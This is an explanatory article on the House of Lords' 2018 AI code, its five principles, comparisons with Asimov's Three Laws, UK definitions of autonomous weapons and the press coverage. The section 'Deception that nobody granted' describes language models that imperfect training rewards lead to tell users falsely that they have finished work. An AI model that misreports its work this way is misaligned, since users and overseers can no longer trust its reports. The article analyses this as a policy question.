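# The House of Lords' 2018 AI code and its comparison to Asimov's Three Laws

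## The report, the five principles and what became of the code

In April 2018 a committee of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament, proposed a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop or use artificial intelligence (AI). The committee suggested five principles as a starting point. The fifth would deny AI any autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings. This reminded several writers of Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which bind the robots in his science fiction.

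Asimov set out the Three Laws in "Runaround", a short story of 1942. Put more briefly, they are:

1. A robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless obeying would break the First Law.
3. A robot must protect itself, unless doing so would break either of the other laws.

The laws are numbered in order of priority, so a robot must refuse an order to hurt someone and must sacrifice itself if necessary to save a person. The First Law's clause about inaction requires a robot to rescue people as well as avoid harming them. In the stories, the manufacturer builds all three laws into the robot's brain.

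### A committee that could only advise

A select committee of the House of Lords is a small group of members whom the House appoints to investigate a subject. The members invite written evidence, question witnesses and publish a report with recommendations. They have no power to govern or make law. Ministers reply to the recommendations in writing and can reject them.

On 29 June 2017 the House appointed its Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence (the Committee) to examine what progress in AI would mean for the economy, ethics and society. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, chaired the Committee, and its thirteen members included the Bishop of Oxford. According to the Committee's report, the House of Lords' *AI in the UK* (2018), it received 223 pieces of written evidence and heard 57 witnesses in 22 sessions between October and December 2017. Members also visited the AI company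 DeepMind and had a lesson in programming a neural network. Clement-Jones later cited "some 225" submissions and 74 recommendations, according to Hansard (2018), the official record of parliamentary debates.

The Committee used the Government's definition of AI as technologies that can perform tasks which would otherwise need human intelligence, such as recognising speech or translating. Unless it stated otherwise, the report used the term for "narrow" systems, each good at particular tasks. The Committee saw little or no progress towards machines with the general abilities of a person, like Asimov's robots.

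The Committee ceased to exist when its report was published on 16 April 2018, according to its page on the UK Parliament website. This left nobody in the Lords with the standing job of pressing ministers for a reply.

### The case for one code

Witnesses had disagreed about whether AI needed laws of its own. Some thought existing law was enough, others wanted immediate action, and a third group preferred to move in stages. Few could name a specific regulation for the Committee to consider. The Committee rejected a blanket law on AI for the time being and left the subject to existing regulators, such as the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection. Organisations could adopt a voluntary code in the meantime.

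Companies had already begun to write their own rules. In January 2017 Ginni Rometty, then chief executive of IBM, proposed three principles, including that AI should augment human labour, not replace it. The accounting-software firm Sage announced five that June. DeepMind set up an ethics unit, an international association of engineers was working on a design manual, and the British Standards Institution had published a guide to the ethical design of robots. Kriti Sharma of Sage told the Committee that she had taken her firm's principles to 1,500 developers in London, but that the effort would fail if each company worked alone. She wanted the Government to help settle on a single checklist for company boards.

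The House of Lords report also contained a commercial argument. Some organisations and public services, according to the report, were reluctant to share data with companies because they did not know what was acceptable. A deal that gave DeepMind access to 1.6 million patient records from the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had made them warier. The Information Commissioner ruled that the deal broke data protection law. The Government had published an ethical framework for public-sector data scientists in May 2016, with six principles, but this had not resolved the uncertainty, and the Committee found that the framework's development had since "lacked a sense of urgency".

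So in paragraph 417 the Committee suggested five overarching principles for what it called an AI Code:

1. AI "should be developed for the common good and benefit of humanity".
2. AI "should operate on principles of intelligibility and fairness".
3. AI "should not be used to diminish the data rights or privacy" of anyone, whether "individuals, families or communities".
4. "All citizens have the right to be educated", so as "to enable them to flourish mentally, emotionally and economically" alongside AI.
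5. "The autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings", the list ends, "should never be vested in artificial intelligence."

The five principles are a mixed list for a code that companies were supposed to sign. A firm can try to make its systems intelligible and fair, but it can hardly deliver the fourth principle, a right to education, which depends mostly on governments and schools. The fifth is a flat prohibition whose terms the Committee did not explain at that point.

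The five principles had less formal standing than the Committee's conclusions. Paragraph 417 presents them as "a starting point in this process". The formal conclusions follow in paragraphs 419 and 420, and only those two went into the numbered list that the Government had to answer. In paragraph 420 the Committee asked the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an advisory body that the Government was then setting up, to draw up and promote a cross-sector code "with a degree of urgency". The AI Council, a planned industry body, and the Alan Turing Institute, the national research centre for AI, were to help. Neither paragraph 419 nor paragraph 420 repeats the five principles, so a drafter could have followed the recommendation exactly and left out the fifth.

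The Committee wanted a fairly practical code, with questions and checklists for the people who design and run AI systems, concrete examples, and separate versions for some sectors. Signatories would at least have to consider setting up an ethics board. The code would have no basis in statute, "at least initially", though it might later serve as the groundwork for a statute. An outside body, perhaps the Centre, would monitor signatories and advise those that fell short. In extreme cases it might withdraw its seal of approval, the heaviest penalty proposed.

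Some of the evidence gave reason to doubt that this would work. Members asked Timothy Lanfear of the chipmaker Nvidia how the company made sure that its staff knew and followed its ethical principles. He struggled to answer, because "as a technologist it is not my core thinking". The Committee thought it unlikely that he was alone, and warned that ethical principles could become "a meaningless box-ticking exercise". The software entrepreneur Mike Lynch argued that only law and regulation would work. He thought voluntary measures would fail while there was no agreement or precedent on what is acceptable, because different people would settle the open questions differently.

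Eileen Burbidge, a technology investor, took the other side. She expected companies that could point to ethics boards and regular policy reviews to win more customers and partners. That gives a firm a reason to be seen to have good governance, but a weaker reason to give up a profitable use of AI that customers never see. The Committee's remedy for this was the outside overseer, which could withdraw a firm's seal.

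### What became of the code

The Centre seems never to have written the AI code. The evidence is mostly that ministers did not mention the code in places where they would have if it had been finished.

Ministers first replied in June 2018, in the UK Government's *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018). They reprinted paragraphs 419 and 420 but neither accepted nor rejected them. They said that many of the ethical themes around data and AI "are not inherently new or unique" and that the Centre would identify what needed doing. Later in the response, they explained that the Government was still setting up the Centre and was about to consult on its role, so they had only partly answered, or had omitted, the recommendations that concerned it. The request for a code was one of these recommendations. The reprinted paragraphs did not include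 the five principles, so ministers did not have to take a view on them.

When the Lords debated the report on 19 November 2018, the Bishop of Oxford said it would be good to see the Government affirm the five principles that afternoon. Lord Stevenson, speaking for the Labour opposition, complained that the Government's written response had not backed the point of the code, which was that a clear statement of what the country expected of companies would give them a competitive advantage. Lord Henley, the minister who closed the debate, did not affirm the principles. For ethics, he referred members to the Centre, which he expected to publish its strategy the following spring. He also recalled the early days of the motor car, when the law held the industry back by requiring a man with a red flag to walk in front of each vehicle.

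Hansard records Henley mentioning a voluntary code of conduct launched that September. This was almost certainly the health department's code for data-driven technology in health and care, not the AI code the Committee had asked for. The Centre, which was to write the AI code, did not yet have a work programme.

Public bodies did acquire ethical principles over the next two years, but from other sources. In 2020 the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the prime minister on ethical standards, looked at AI and counted three sets of principles meant to guide the public sector. The *Government Response to the Committee on Standards in Public Life's 2020 Report* quotes its list: the FAST SUM Principles from the Alan Turing Institute, the principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the Government's own Data Ethics Framework. The Lords' five principles were not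 included. Ministers agreed that so many principles "may lead to confusion", which was close to the Lords committee's 2018 complaint about companies.

In October 2020 Lord Hollick, another former member of the Committee, asked ministers whether government, industry and academia needed a framework for ethical AI, and whether it should be statutory. In her reply, recorded in the House of Lords' *Corrected oral evidence* (2020), the digital minister Caroline Dinenage cited the Data Ethics Framework and a guide to using AI in the public sector, both meant for public bodies. She judged the existing legal instruments "sufficient for now". She did not offer a code that also covered private companies, which would have been the natural answer to Hollick's question.

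That hearing was part of the Lords Liaison Committee's follow-up on the recommendations of committees that had closed. The Committee's report, *No Room for Complacency*, came out on 18 December 2020. Its members thought the question of principles was largely settled. According to the UK Parliament's *No room for government complacency on artificial intelligence, says new Lords report* (2020), the Government should move on "from deciding what the ethics are" to building them into AI systems. The Committee asked the Centre to publish national standards in two parts, one for the development of AI and one for its use by policymakers and businesses. This was nearly the same as the 2018 request, which suggests that the Centre had not met it.

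Ministers replied in February 2021 with the UK Government's *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They again pointed to guidance for the public sector and wrote that they were still considering what the Centre should do. Its planned functions were to monitor AI, work with partners and test possible interventions, and did not include writing a code or a national standard.

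By May 2022 Clement-Jones had stopped pressing for the Committee's wording. In a debate recorded in Hansard (2022), he spoke of "what are now commonly accepted ethical principles" and paid tribute to "the right reverend Prelate", presumably the Bishop of Oxford, for having had the idea first. But the principles he wanted embedded across government, business and society were the OECD's. He was also still waiting for the Government's White Paper (a formal policy statement) on how it planned to regulate AI.

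The White Paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, appeared in March 2023. It too had five principles, and the coincidence of number invites confusion, but they are a different five:

- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress (a person's means of challenging a decision and having it put right)

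The White Paper's five principles overlap mainly with the Lords' second principle, on intelligibility and fairness. None of them corresponds to the right to education. The closest to the Lords' fifth principle is safety, which concerns how reliably a system works and does not forbid giving it any kind of power. Ministers addressed their principles to existing regulators, each of which was to apply them in its own field, whereas the Committee had wanted companies and public bodies to sign up directly.

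In February 2024 the Government confirmed this approach in its response to the consultation on the White Paper. The Committee on Standards in Public Life's *AI follow up report* describes the approach as still in line with the committee's advice on the role of existing regulators. Also in February 2024, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which the Lords had picked to write and oversee the code, became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

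In March 2025 Baroness Griffin of Princethorpe asked what plans the Government had for an ethical framework for AI. In her answer, published in the UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Baroness Jones of Whitchurch described AI assurance, which tests whether AI systems do what their makers claim, as "crucial".

By 23 June 2026, Clement-Jones had lost patience with voluntary schemes. Speaking that day about international governance rather than the 2018 code, he asked whether the UK should now champion binding obligations, given that voluntary commitments "have clearly failed to hold either Governments or developers to account" (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). This was close to the position Lynch had put to Clement-Jones's Committee. Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied for the Government that UK regulation is largely based on a sector-by-sector approach.

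## What the fifth principle says and leaves undefined

The fifth principle is that nobody should ever vest "the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings" in AI. The part of the report that proposes the AI code defines none of these words, so a company that signed up would have had to work out for itself what it was promising. That part also gives no argument for the principle. The nearest thing to a reason is the Committee's remark that the public are entitled to reassurance that AI will not be used "to exploit or manipulate them", which is relevant to deception but not to killing.

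To vest a power in someone is to grant it formally, so the fifth principle binds whoever does the granting, such as a designer, a company or a general, whereas Asimov's First Law binds the robot. "Power" is ambiguous because it can mean either authority, such as a police officer's power to arrest, or ability, such as a tiger's power to kill. "Vested" suggests authority, but an engineer who connects a program to a gun gives the program the ability to shoot, whether or not anyone has authorised it to.

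The word "autonomous" limits the principle to power that AI uses without human control. If a fraudster has AI write a convincing email, then picks the victim and sends it, the fraudster has kept control, so the principle does not seem to cover the case.

"Hurt, destroy or deceive" covers three different harms to human beings, so the principle does not apply to a machine that wrecks an empty building. "Hurt" is the vaguest of the three verbs. The House of Lords report opens by describing an ordinary day full of AI, in which software detects suspicious activity on a bank account and stops it without asking anyone. If the software is wrong and the customer cannot pay for a train home, it has hurt the customer in one ordinary sense of the word. The Committee can hardly have meant to include this kind of harm, since it described such systems, which card companies were already using, without complaint.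 It presumably meant bodily injury or something about as serious.

"Never" allows no exception for self-defence, consent or a good cause. The principle therefore appears to rule out a warship's automatic defences, which may have only seconds to fire on an attacking aircraft, as well as a poker program that bluffs and a decoy server that misleads hackers. Anyone who wants to permit these systems can't claim an exception and has to argue instead that they are not autonomous, or do not hurt or deceive people, and the principle leaves those terms undefined.

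Some of the wording is older than the report. *Top priest shares ‘The Ten Commandments of A.I.’ for ethical computing* (Middleton, 2018) reports that Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford and a member of the Committee, presented ten "commandments" for AI at a London seminar on 27 February 2018. The list appears in Christian Today's *Bishop issues '10 commandments of Artificial Intelligence'*. The ninth commandment is almost the same as the fifth principle, but covers only the power "to hurt or destroy". A separate commandment barred the use of AI for crime or to subvert democracy, truth or courtesy in public debate. The Committee's list has no such item, though the word "deceive" in the fifth principle may be what remains of it.

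Croft's own commentary on the principles fits that guess. Explaining the fifth principle in *Bishop of Oxford on Developing Artificial Intelligence in the UK*, Croft (2018) mentioned autonomous weapons, cyberwarfare and "covert attempts to change perceptions of truth and public opinion". This is one member's view, but it is more detailed than anything in the code passage. However, the word "autonomous" would exclude much of what worried Croft, because people who run propaganda campaigns usually choose the message and audience themselves and use AI as a tool.

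### The weapons passage and the Harpy drone

The report's passage on autonomous weapons, in paragraphs 334 to 346, is the best guide to what "hurt" and "destroy" mean. The Committee admitted that it had not studied the subject as deeply as a full inquiry would. It set aside military logistics and planning, which no witness found contentious, and concentrated on weapons, but its witnesses could not agree on which weapons were autonomous.

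Human control comes in degrees, which is part of the difficulty. Noel Sharkey, a professor of robotics at the University of Sheffield, described several levels to the Committee. A person chooses the British Brimstone missile's target beforehand, but the missile can change course to find it. The American Patriot system fires on its own unless a person vetoes the launch within a brief period. Fully autonomous weapons seek out targets that no person has chosen. Sharkey added that manufacturers tend to play up their products' autonomy in marketing and play it down before the United Nations.

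The UK defined autonomy unusually narrowly. Under Ministry of Defence guidance from September 2017, an "automated" system follows a predefined set of rules, so anyone who knows the rules can predict its output. An "autonomous" system is "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and can choose among courses of action without depending on human oversight. The Committee remarked that this could imply at least some level of sentience. The United States called a weapon autonomous if, once switched on, it could select and attack targets "without further intervention by a human operator".

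Whether the Israeli Harpy drone counts as an autonomous weapon depends on the definition chosen. It loiters over an area, picks a target and attacks it. Alvin Wilby of the defence company Thales told the Committee that it was an autonomous weapon, already used in armed conflict. Sharkey disagreed and called it a relatively simple computational system.

Suppose a Harpy drone, which homes in on radar signals, destroys a radar station and kills its crew. By the British definition the drone is only automated, because it matches a signal against a preset pattern. It doesn't understand why a commander wants the radar destroyed, and couldn't choose another way to achieve the same end. An army that launches it has therefore not vested autonomous power in it, and the fifth principle permits the launch. By the American definition the drone is autonomous, because nobody intervenes between launch and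 explosion, so the principle forbids it.

Major Kitty McKendrick, a visiting fellow at the think tank Chatham House, gave the Committee an argument for the British side. She would not call a weapon "genuinely autonomous" if it looks for features someone has specified, because it acts "in accordance with a predictable program". But the results can still be unpredictable. The operator knows that the Harpy will attack a radar, but may not know which one or who is standing next to it. If the purpose of the principle is to keep a person responsible for each decision to kill, the American test serves it better.

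Building on Sharkey's doubt, one could also argue that the Harpy is too simple to count as AI, which would put it outside the principle under any definition of autonomy. But that argument is hard to reconcile with the Committee's broad definition of AI, since choosing a target is surely a task that would otherwise need human intelligence.

The Committee recommended that the UK bring its definition into line with "the rest of the world", with a panel of military and AI experts to agree the wording within eight months, by mid-December 2018. But the rest of the world did not share one definition. Of the eight that the report lists, the Harpy easily meets Austria's, which includes weapons with "a lesser degree" of human control, but probably fails Italy's, which covers systems that adapt independently of any pre-programming and are entirely beyond human control.

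The Committee asked for a clearer definition of autonomous weapons, whatever the merits of a ban, but did not call for a ban itself. At the time, twenty-two countries supported a ban and the UK Government opposed it. The fifth principle, some seventy paragraphs later, uses the word "never". If the Committee had meant this to bind the armed forces, it would have been proposing a ban in a voluntary code, without arguing for it. More likely it was stating an ideal, and press reports that the code would ban killer robots were exaggerated.

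### What became of the definition

The UK Government replied in June 2018 that the Ministry of Defence had "no plans to change the definition of an autonomous system", and noted that a UN expert group was still trying to agree on one. In the Lords debate that November, a month before the eight-month deadline, Lord Clement-Jones complained that the ministry was relying on a distinction "which no other country shares". He called this "deeply worrying", especially as the UK appeared to be developing autonomous drone weaponry (Hansard, 2018).

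By 2023 the UK had no operational definition of autonomous weapons. This surprised another temporary Lords committee, on AI in weapon systems, according to UK Parliament's *Government warned to proceed with caution in development and use of AI*. The committee's report, *Proceed with Caution*, published that December, offered two definitions. A "fully" autonomous weapon could, once activated, identify, select and engage targets with lethal force without further intervention by an operator. A "partially" autonomous weapon made some of its own decisions in critical functions such as identification or engagement. The Harpy would meet the first definition, which is close to the American one.

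Ministers declined to adopt either definition. In 2018 their reason had been that nobody agreed on one. In *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (UK Government, 2024), they argued instead that any official definition would become the starting point for a treaty banning certain weapons, which would threaten British defence interests "at the worst possible time", given Russia's war in Ukraine. They also objected that a definition based on what a system could do would cover weapons whose operators never let them act alone, which is a fair point against the proposed wording.

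In the same response, ministers came close to the spirit of the fifth principle when they wrote that accountability for military effects "can never be delegated to a machine". But they wanted human involvement to vary with the context and to include decisions made throughout a weapon's life, such as its design, its testing and the limits set before launch. A fast air-defence system might need more autonomy than a weapon used in a crowded city. On that view, a commander who launched a Harpy within careful limits might have kept enough control. When peers debated the subject in April 2024, some wanted much more caution and others wanted less restraint so that the UK could get ahead of its adversaries, Computer Weekly reported.

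The UK does not seem to have adopted a definition since. On 20 October 2026 Uma Kumaran, answering for the Foreign Office, described British support for UN discussions and for "safe, legal and ethical" military AI, but the answer did not define an autonomous weapon (UK Parliament, *Armed Conflict*, 2026). *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the Defence Investment Plan still allocates over $6.6 billion to autonomous systems by 2030.

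In 2017 the Ministry of Defence wrote that fully autonomous weapons did not exist and were unlikely to exist for many years, "if at all". Cole and Wilkinson describe a fully autonomous Russian drone that killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026. It was reportedly the first documented case in Ukraine of a weapon killing civilians with no human involvement.

On 4 September 2026 the UN expert group agreed by consensus to describe a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The Harpy fits this description too. The lawyer Aurel Sari calls the wording a mixed success in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Because it depends on what a system can do, a sensor or a data-analysis program might count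 as part of a weapon merely because it could supply one with data. British ministers had raised much the same worry about capability in 2024. The UK takes part in the group, so it presumably did not block the wording, but that does not make it British policy.

On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to two more years of talks to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but did not commit to making it binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). About 100 countries had wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026) reported. The talks run by consensus, so any one country can block the result. The American definition is the clearer of the two in the Harpy case, but Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t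 Need an Overhaul* that the Pentagon's definitions need an update.

### "Deceive" and the voice at the bank

The report has no comparable passage explaining "deceive", but its opening scene provides a test case. After the software stops the suspicious activity, the customer rings the bank, and someone called Sarah answers and helps to order a new card. The customer soon realises that Sarah is software that sounds just like a person, and is a little unnerved at not having noticed sooner, but does "not particularly mind" because Sarah got the job done.

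The customer held a false belief for a while, and the bank had encouraged it by giving its software a human name and voice. But Sarah never claims to be human in the scene, and nobody loses anything. One could also say that any deception was the bank's, since its staff chose the name and voice before the call, and that Sarah's power to deceive was therefore not autonomous. By the same argument, though, the Harpy would not be autonomous either, since its makers decided in advance what it would look for. Anyone who considers the drone autonomous because no person intervenes once it is in the air should say the same of Sarah once the call begins.

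The Committee probably did not think that Sarah broke its rule, because it told the story without criticism. Croft worried that people might soon not know whether a caller from their bank was human, but he raised this under the second principle, on intelligibility and fairness. The matching commandment in his earlier list also required AI to be "well signposted", but the Committee's version omits those words. Elsewhere the Committee asked industry for a voluntary way to tell consumers when AI makes "significant or sensitive decisions" about them, and replacing a bank card is unlikely to count as one. So the report contains no clear duty to tell the customer that Sarah is not human.

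The case gets harder if the customer asks whether Sarah is a person and the software answers yes. Most people would call that deception, even if the new card arrives on time. If someone at the bank scripted that answer, the bank has plainly broken the principle, or at least its spirit. But the software may have generated the false answer without a script.

### Deception that nobody granted

Modern language models compose their own replies. Developers train them partly by rewarding answers and actions that score well, but the scoring is imperfect. If a grader cannot tell finished work from a convincing false claim that the work is finished, both get the same reward, and training can strengthen a habit of deception that the developers didn't intend.

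Suppose a developer tests such a model before release and finds that it often tells users it has finished work that it has not done. Nobody at the company wanted this or wrote it into the program. The company can release the model anyway or hold it back.

Whether the fifth principle applies here depends on what "vested" and "power" mean. If power means authority, the principle does not apply, because the developer never authorised the model to deceive anyone and can hardly have granted a habit that it discovered only in testing. The rest of the report gives this reading some support. The dangers it describes under criminal misuse come from people who use AI for bad ends. When the Committee considered an algorithm that "learns and evolves of its own accord", it asked who would be legally liable for the damage and referred the question to the Law Commission, the body that reviews the law. It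 did not suggest that the developer had granted the algorithm a power to do harm.

If power means ability, a developer gives a model power by releasing it. A firm that hands its chequebook to a clerk it knows to be a fraudster has not authorised fraud, but it has given the clerk the power to commit it. Likewise, a developer that has seen its model deceive people in tests and then lets it act unsupervised has given it the power to deceive. Chris Reed, a law professor, gave the Committee an argument that supports this reading. "You never apply law to technology", he said, because law applies to people and the way they use it, so there is always someone to hold responsible. On this reading, the developer must hold the model back or at least keep a person in control of what it does.

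The second reading is better, at least when the developer knows that the model deceives people. How the habit arose in training matters little to the person the model misleads, and releasing the model is as deliberate as formally granting it a power. A rule that covered only intended deception would also give developers a reason not to check for it.

But this reading makes "never" very hard to satisfy. Tests cover only some of the situations a model will meet, so a developer can never be sure that the model will not deceive someone. Taken literally, the principle might then bar any such model from acting unsupervised. A workable rule would have to specify how much testing a developer must do and how much deception is acceptable.

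## Who compared the code to Asimov's laws, and why

At least three publications likened the five principles to Asimov's Three Laws: an entertainment website, a barristers' blog and a workplace trade publication. All three did so in passing, and none compared the two lists item by item.

The most prominent comparison is the headline of a Nerdist article, *UK Government Outlines Isaac Asimov-Style Rules to Protect Us from Artificial Intelligence*. Nerdist wrote that the principles "feel like something straight from Isaac Asimov himself", and that the AI code stood out in such a long report "because we've seen too many sci-fi movies". The article mentions *Ex Machina*, *The Matrix* and *I, Robot*, which takes its title from a book of Asimov's stories. Nerdist noted that the principles sound like guidelines for developers as much as rules for a program, but suggested that the difference might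 be only semantic. The article ends with the hope that the principles will prove "slightly less perfect" than Asimov's laws, presumably a joke about how often the laws go wrong in the stories.

*Can we build AI that doesn't turn on us?* (2018), published on the barristers' UK Human Rights Blog two days after the report, was gloomier. It describes the Committee's proposals as an "echo" of the Three Laws, which it prints in full. It quotes only the fifth of the Committee's five principles and does not mention that the other four exist.

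The post drew on a podcast in which the neuroscientist Sam Harris and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed machines far more intelligent than people, and concluded that no ethical code could reliably stop such a machine from deceiving or destroying us. The comparison with fiction suited the post's argument that written rules, whether Asimov's or the Lords', would not be enough. One reader, Ian Josephs, called Asimov's First Law "ridiculous" because a robot that came across a street brawl could not separate the fighters without harming someone, and the law would also forbid it to stand by while they harmed each other.

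Workplace Insight made the comparison as a light aside on 16 April 2018, the day the report was published. Its article, *Artificial intelligence should have a clear ethical dimension, claims new government report*, mostly repeats Parliament's press notice, but the writer added that the list of principles "will delight fans of Isaac Asimov" and illustrated the piece with the cover of his book *Robot Visions*.

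Nerdist learned of the report from the technology site Gizmodo, but Gizmodo's story, published on Gizmodo Australia as *UK Government Proposes Five Basic Principles To Keep Humans Safe From AI*, never mentions Asimov. Nerdist's headline is similar, also attributing the principles to the UK government and presenting them as protection for people, so Nerdist's writer probably took the story from Gizmodo and added Asimov. None of the three publications that made the comparison cites the others, and they may well have thought of it independently.

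### Coverage without Asimov

Other reporters introduced the story differently. In the Guardian, Hern (2018) began with a warning from the Committee's chairman about Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy then at the centre of a scandal over Facebook users' data. MIT Technology Review's *UK lawmakers want to bring good old British decorum to the AI industry* listed all five principles and joked about Facebook, but not about robots.

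The legal press was more interested in whether AI needed new laws. The Law Society Gazette, a magazine for solicitors, quoted the Law Society's advice to the Committee that it would be better to wait until AI had developed further. Its article printed the five principles but did not mention Asimov.

Some writers chose a more frightening example from science fiction. *5 core principles to keep AI ethical* (Smith, 2018), written for the World Economic Forum, opened with *The Terminator* and then discussed a 2017 open letter in which more than 100 technology leaders warned the United Nations about autonomous weapons. Asimov's robots have built-in safeguards, whereas the Terminator is a machine sent to kill, so the two references give quite different impressions of what worried the Committee.

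The Committee does not seem to have encouraged the comparison with Asimov. Neither the report's summary nor its chapter on public attitudes to AI mentions him, although that chapter begins with popular culture. According to Hansard, none of the 22 members who spoke in the November 2018 debate mentioned him either, though two mentioned the Terminator. Lord Suri blamed such films for the public's mistrust of AI. The Bishop of Oxford said his own "stock image" of AI had changed from the Terminator to a supermarket loyalty card that silently collects data.

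Members of the Committee instead called the principles a new Magna Carta. Baroness Grender recalled that Lord Giddens had done so in an article, and she agreed with him. Magna Carta limited the power of a king, so the comparison suggests that they saw the principles more as limits on powerful people and companies than as rules for machines. Lord Clement-Jones probably came closest to Asimov when he said he repeated to himself almost daily that AI "should be our servant not our master".

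### Why Asimov came to mind

Apart from Nerdist's remark about films, none of the three publications explained why it thought of Asimov, so the causes have to be inferred.

One likely cause of the comparison is the way Parliament presented the report. The five principles are on page 125 of about 180, but Parliament's press notice, *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords committee*, puts them in a numbered list near the top, straight after the chairman's remarks. A reporter in a hurry would have seen a few short rules about AI, the last of which forbids giving it the power to hurt people, and these resemble Asimov's laws much more than the whole report does.

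A small difference in wording helps to show who relied on the notice. The report's fourth principle begins "All citizens have the right to be educated", while the notice has "should have the right". The change may only be there to match the "should" in the other principles, but it turns a statement that the right exists into a call for it, which is more realistic for a voluntary code.

Workplace Insight printed "should have", as expected from an article that copied so much of the press notice. The Law Society Gazette did too, although it also quoted the report. Gizmodo Australia, Nerdist and MIT Technology Review printed "have". Nerdist also said the principles were in chapter 9, so its writer had probably looked at the report or copied the list from Gizmodo. The press notice may therefore explain Workplace Insight's comparison, but probably not Nerdist's.

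The fifth principle must also have helped prompt the comparison. Quoted alone, it sounds like the First Law, since both are about machines harming human beings. The UK Human Rights Blog quoted it without the other four, and Workplace Insight put it in the opening paragraph, ahead of the full list. The likeness is weaker when the principle follows others about data rights and education. But Nerdist printed all five and still made the comparison, perhaps because its readers like science fiction.

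Journalists were also used to introducing AI ethics this way. In June 2017 the Royal Society and the British Academy published a joint report on governing the use of data. BBC News' *The one law of robotics* introduced the report with the Three Laws and a photograph of a robot. The academies had proposed one overarching principle, that humans should flourish, and Dame Ottoline Leyser of the Royal Society told the BBC that "Asimov's principles can be subsumed into that". She may have been answering a question about Asimov, but she was evidently comfortable with the comparison.

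The academies' report was even less like Asimov's laws than the Lords' list was. It had four principles under its overarching one, covering matters such as transparency and learning from success and failure. The BBC News story moved on from robots to software that tutors students and insurers that might set premiums from people's online behaviour. Although the report was about data, it became a story about the laws of robotics. The Lords' list was even easier to compare to those laws because it ended with a ban on hurting people.

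Earlier in 2017, New Atlas' *Move over Asimov* had made a similar comparison, saying that the Asilomar AI Principles read "like an extended version" of the Three Laws. The Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from new technology, had drawn up these 23 principles with AI researchers and kept only those that 90 per cent of the scientists at a conference supported. Some of the principles concern safety and weapons, but others are about cooperation between researchers and what AI research should be for.

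The European Parliament had already cited Asimov's laws in a resolution on civil law rules for robotics, adopted in February 2017. The resolution treats the laws as addressed to the people who design, produce and operate robots, because the laws cannot be converted into machine code. There is no sign that the writers who covered the Lords report had read the resolution, but it shows that by 2018 Asimov was being cited in official documents as well as in headlines.

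Chapter 2 of the House of Lords report describes AI in popular culture as "light-years away" from the more complex and mundane reality. The Committee thought that someone who knew AI only from fiction and the news could be forgiven for picturing a humanoid robot, "with or without murderous intentions". Many witnesses connected with AI development blamed Hollywood and inaccurate reporting for the public's fears. Some complained that talk of superintelligent machines distracted from more immediate problems, and some feared a public backlash like the one against genetically modified crops.

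Publications also had a commercial motive. Sarah O'Connor, employment correspondent of the Financial Times, told the Committee that an article with "robots or artificial intelligence" in the headline was guaranteed to get twice as many clicks, though this sounds like a journalist's rule of thumb rather than a measured result. The motive better explains why so many publications covered a long parliamentary report, and why some put killer robots in the headline. It can't explain why they chose Asimov, because almost any headline about the report would have mentioned artificial intelligence anyway.

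Writers may also have needed a familiar way to explain AI to readers who knew little about it. In a survey for the Royal Society, published in April 2017, 76 per cent of people had heard of computers that could recognise speech and answer questions, but only 9 per cent had heard the term "machine learning". Asimov's laws are short, and readers can understand them without knowing anything about how AI works.

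Some witnesses criticised researchers rather than the media. Kathleen Richardson and Nika Mahnič told the Committee that scientists often exaggerated what AI could do to win research grants. Sir David Spiegelhalter, president of the Royal Statistical Society, thought that researchers were ultimately responsible for making the subject clear, and asked why they weren't working with journalists to get better stories published. The Committee called media coverage of AI "extensive and important", conceded that it could occasionally be sensationalist, and did not want the Government to interfere.

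### Errors in the coverage

The Lords Committee wrote the report, including the five principles, mainly for the UK Government, and the House of Lords published it. The most common mistake was to credit the principles to the Government. Gizmodo and Nerdist both did so in their headlines, although the text of Gizmodo Australia's story correctly names the Committee and explains that it was not asking for its code to become law. Workplace Insight's headline called the document a "government report". Smith wrote that the Government had published a report commissioned by the Committee.

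The mistake made the principles sound like official policy, so Nerdist readers could reasonably have thought that Britain was about to impose rules on AI.

The UK Human Rights Blog called the fifth principle the report's "main recommendation", but it was one of five suggestions for the code and was not among the report's 74 formal recommendations. *Lords report calls for ethical artificial intelligence* (2018), by Committee member Lord (Chris) Holmes, more accurately describes the code as a whole as "one key recommendation". The blog also presented the code as a response to the risk that AI would outstrip human intelligence. The Committee discussed that prospect but concluded that the real risks were "far more mundane", and the post itself later acknowledged that the report was mostly about more limited systems.

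The Law Society Gazette also reported that the proposed code would include a ban on autonomous weapons, or "killer robots". The Committee did not call for a ban, though the word "never" in the fifth principle makes that reading understandable. ITPro's *House of Lords: AI needs an ethical code of practice* reported a call to ban the development of any AI with the "potential" to hurt, destroy or deceive people. The fifth principle is about giving AI autonomous power, not about developing it, and a ban on anything with the potential to hurt someone would cover a great deal of ordinary software.

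PoliticsHome's *Government risks ‘stumbling into dangerous territory’ over the use of ‘killer robots’* combined two parts of the report. According to the article, peers had warned that weapons with the power to "hurt, destroy or deceive" might be developed unless the Government controlled AI better. Those quoted words come from the fifth principle, which covers AI in general. The warning about dangerous territory comes from the passage on weapons and concerns the Government's unclear definition.

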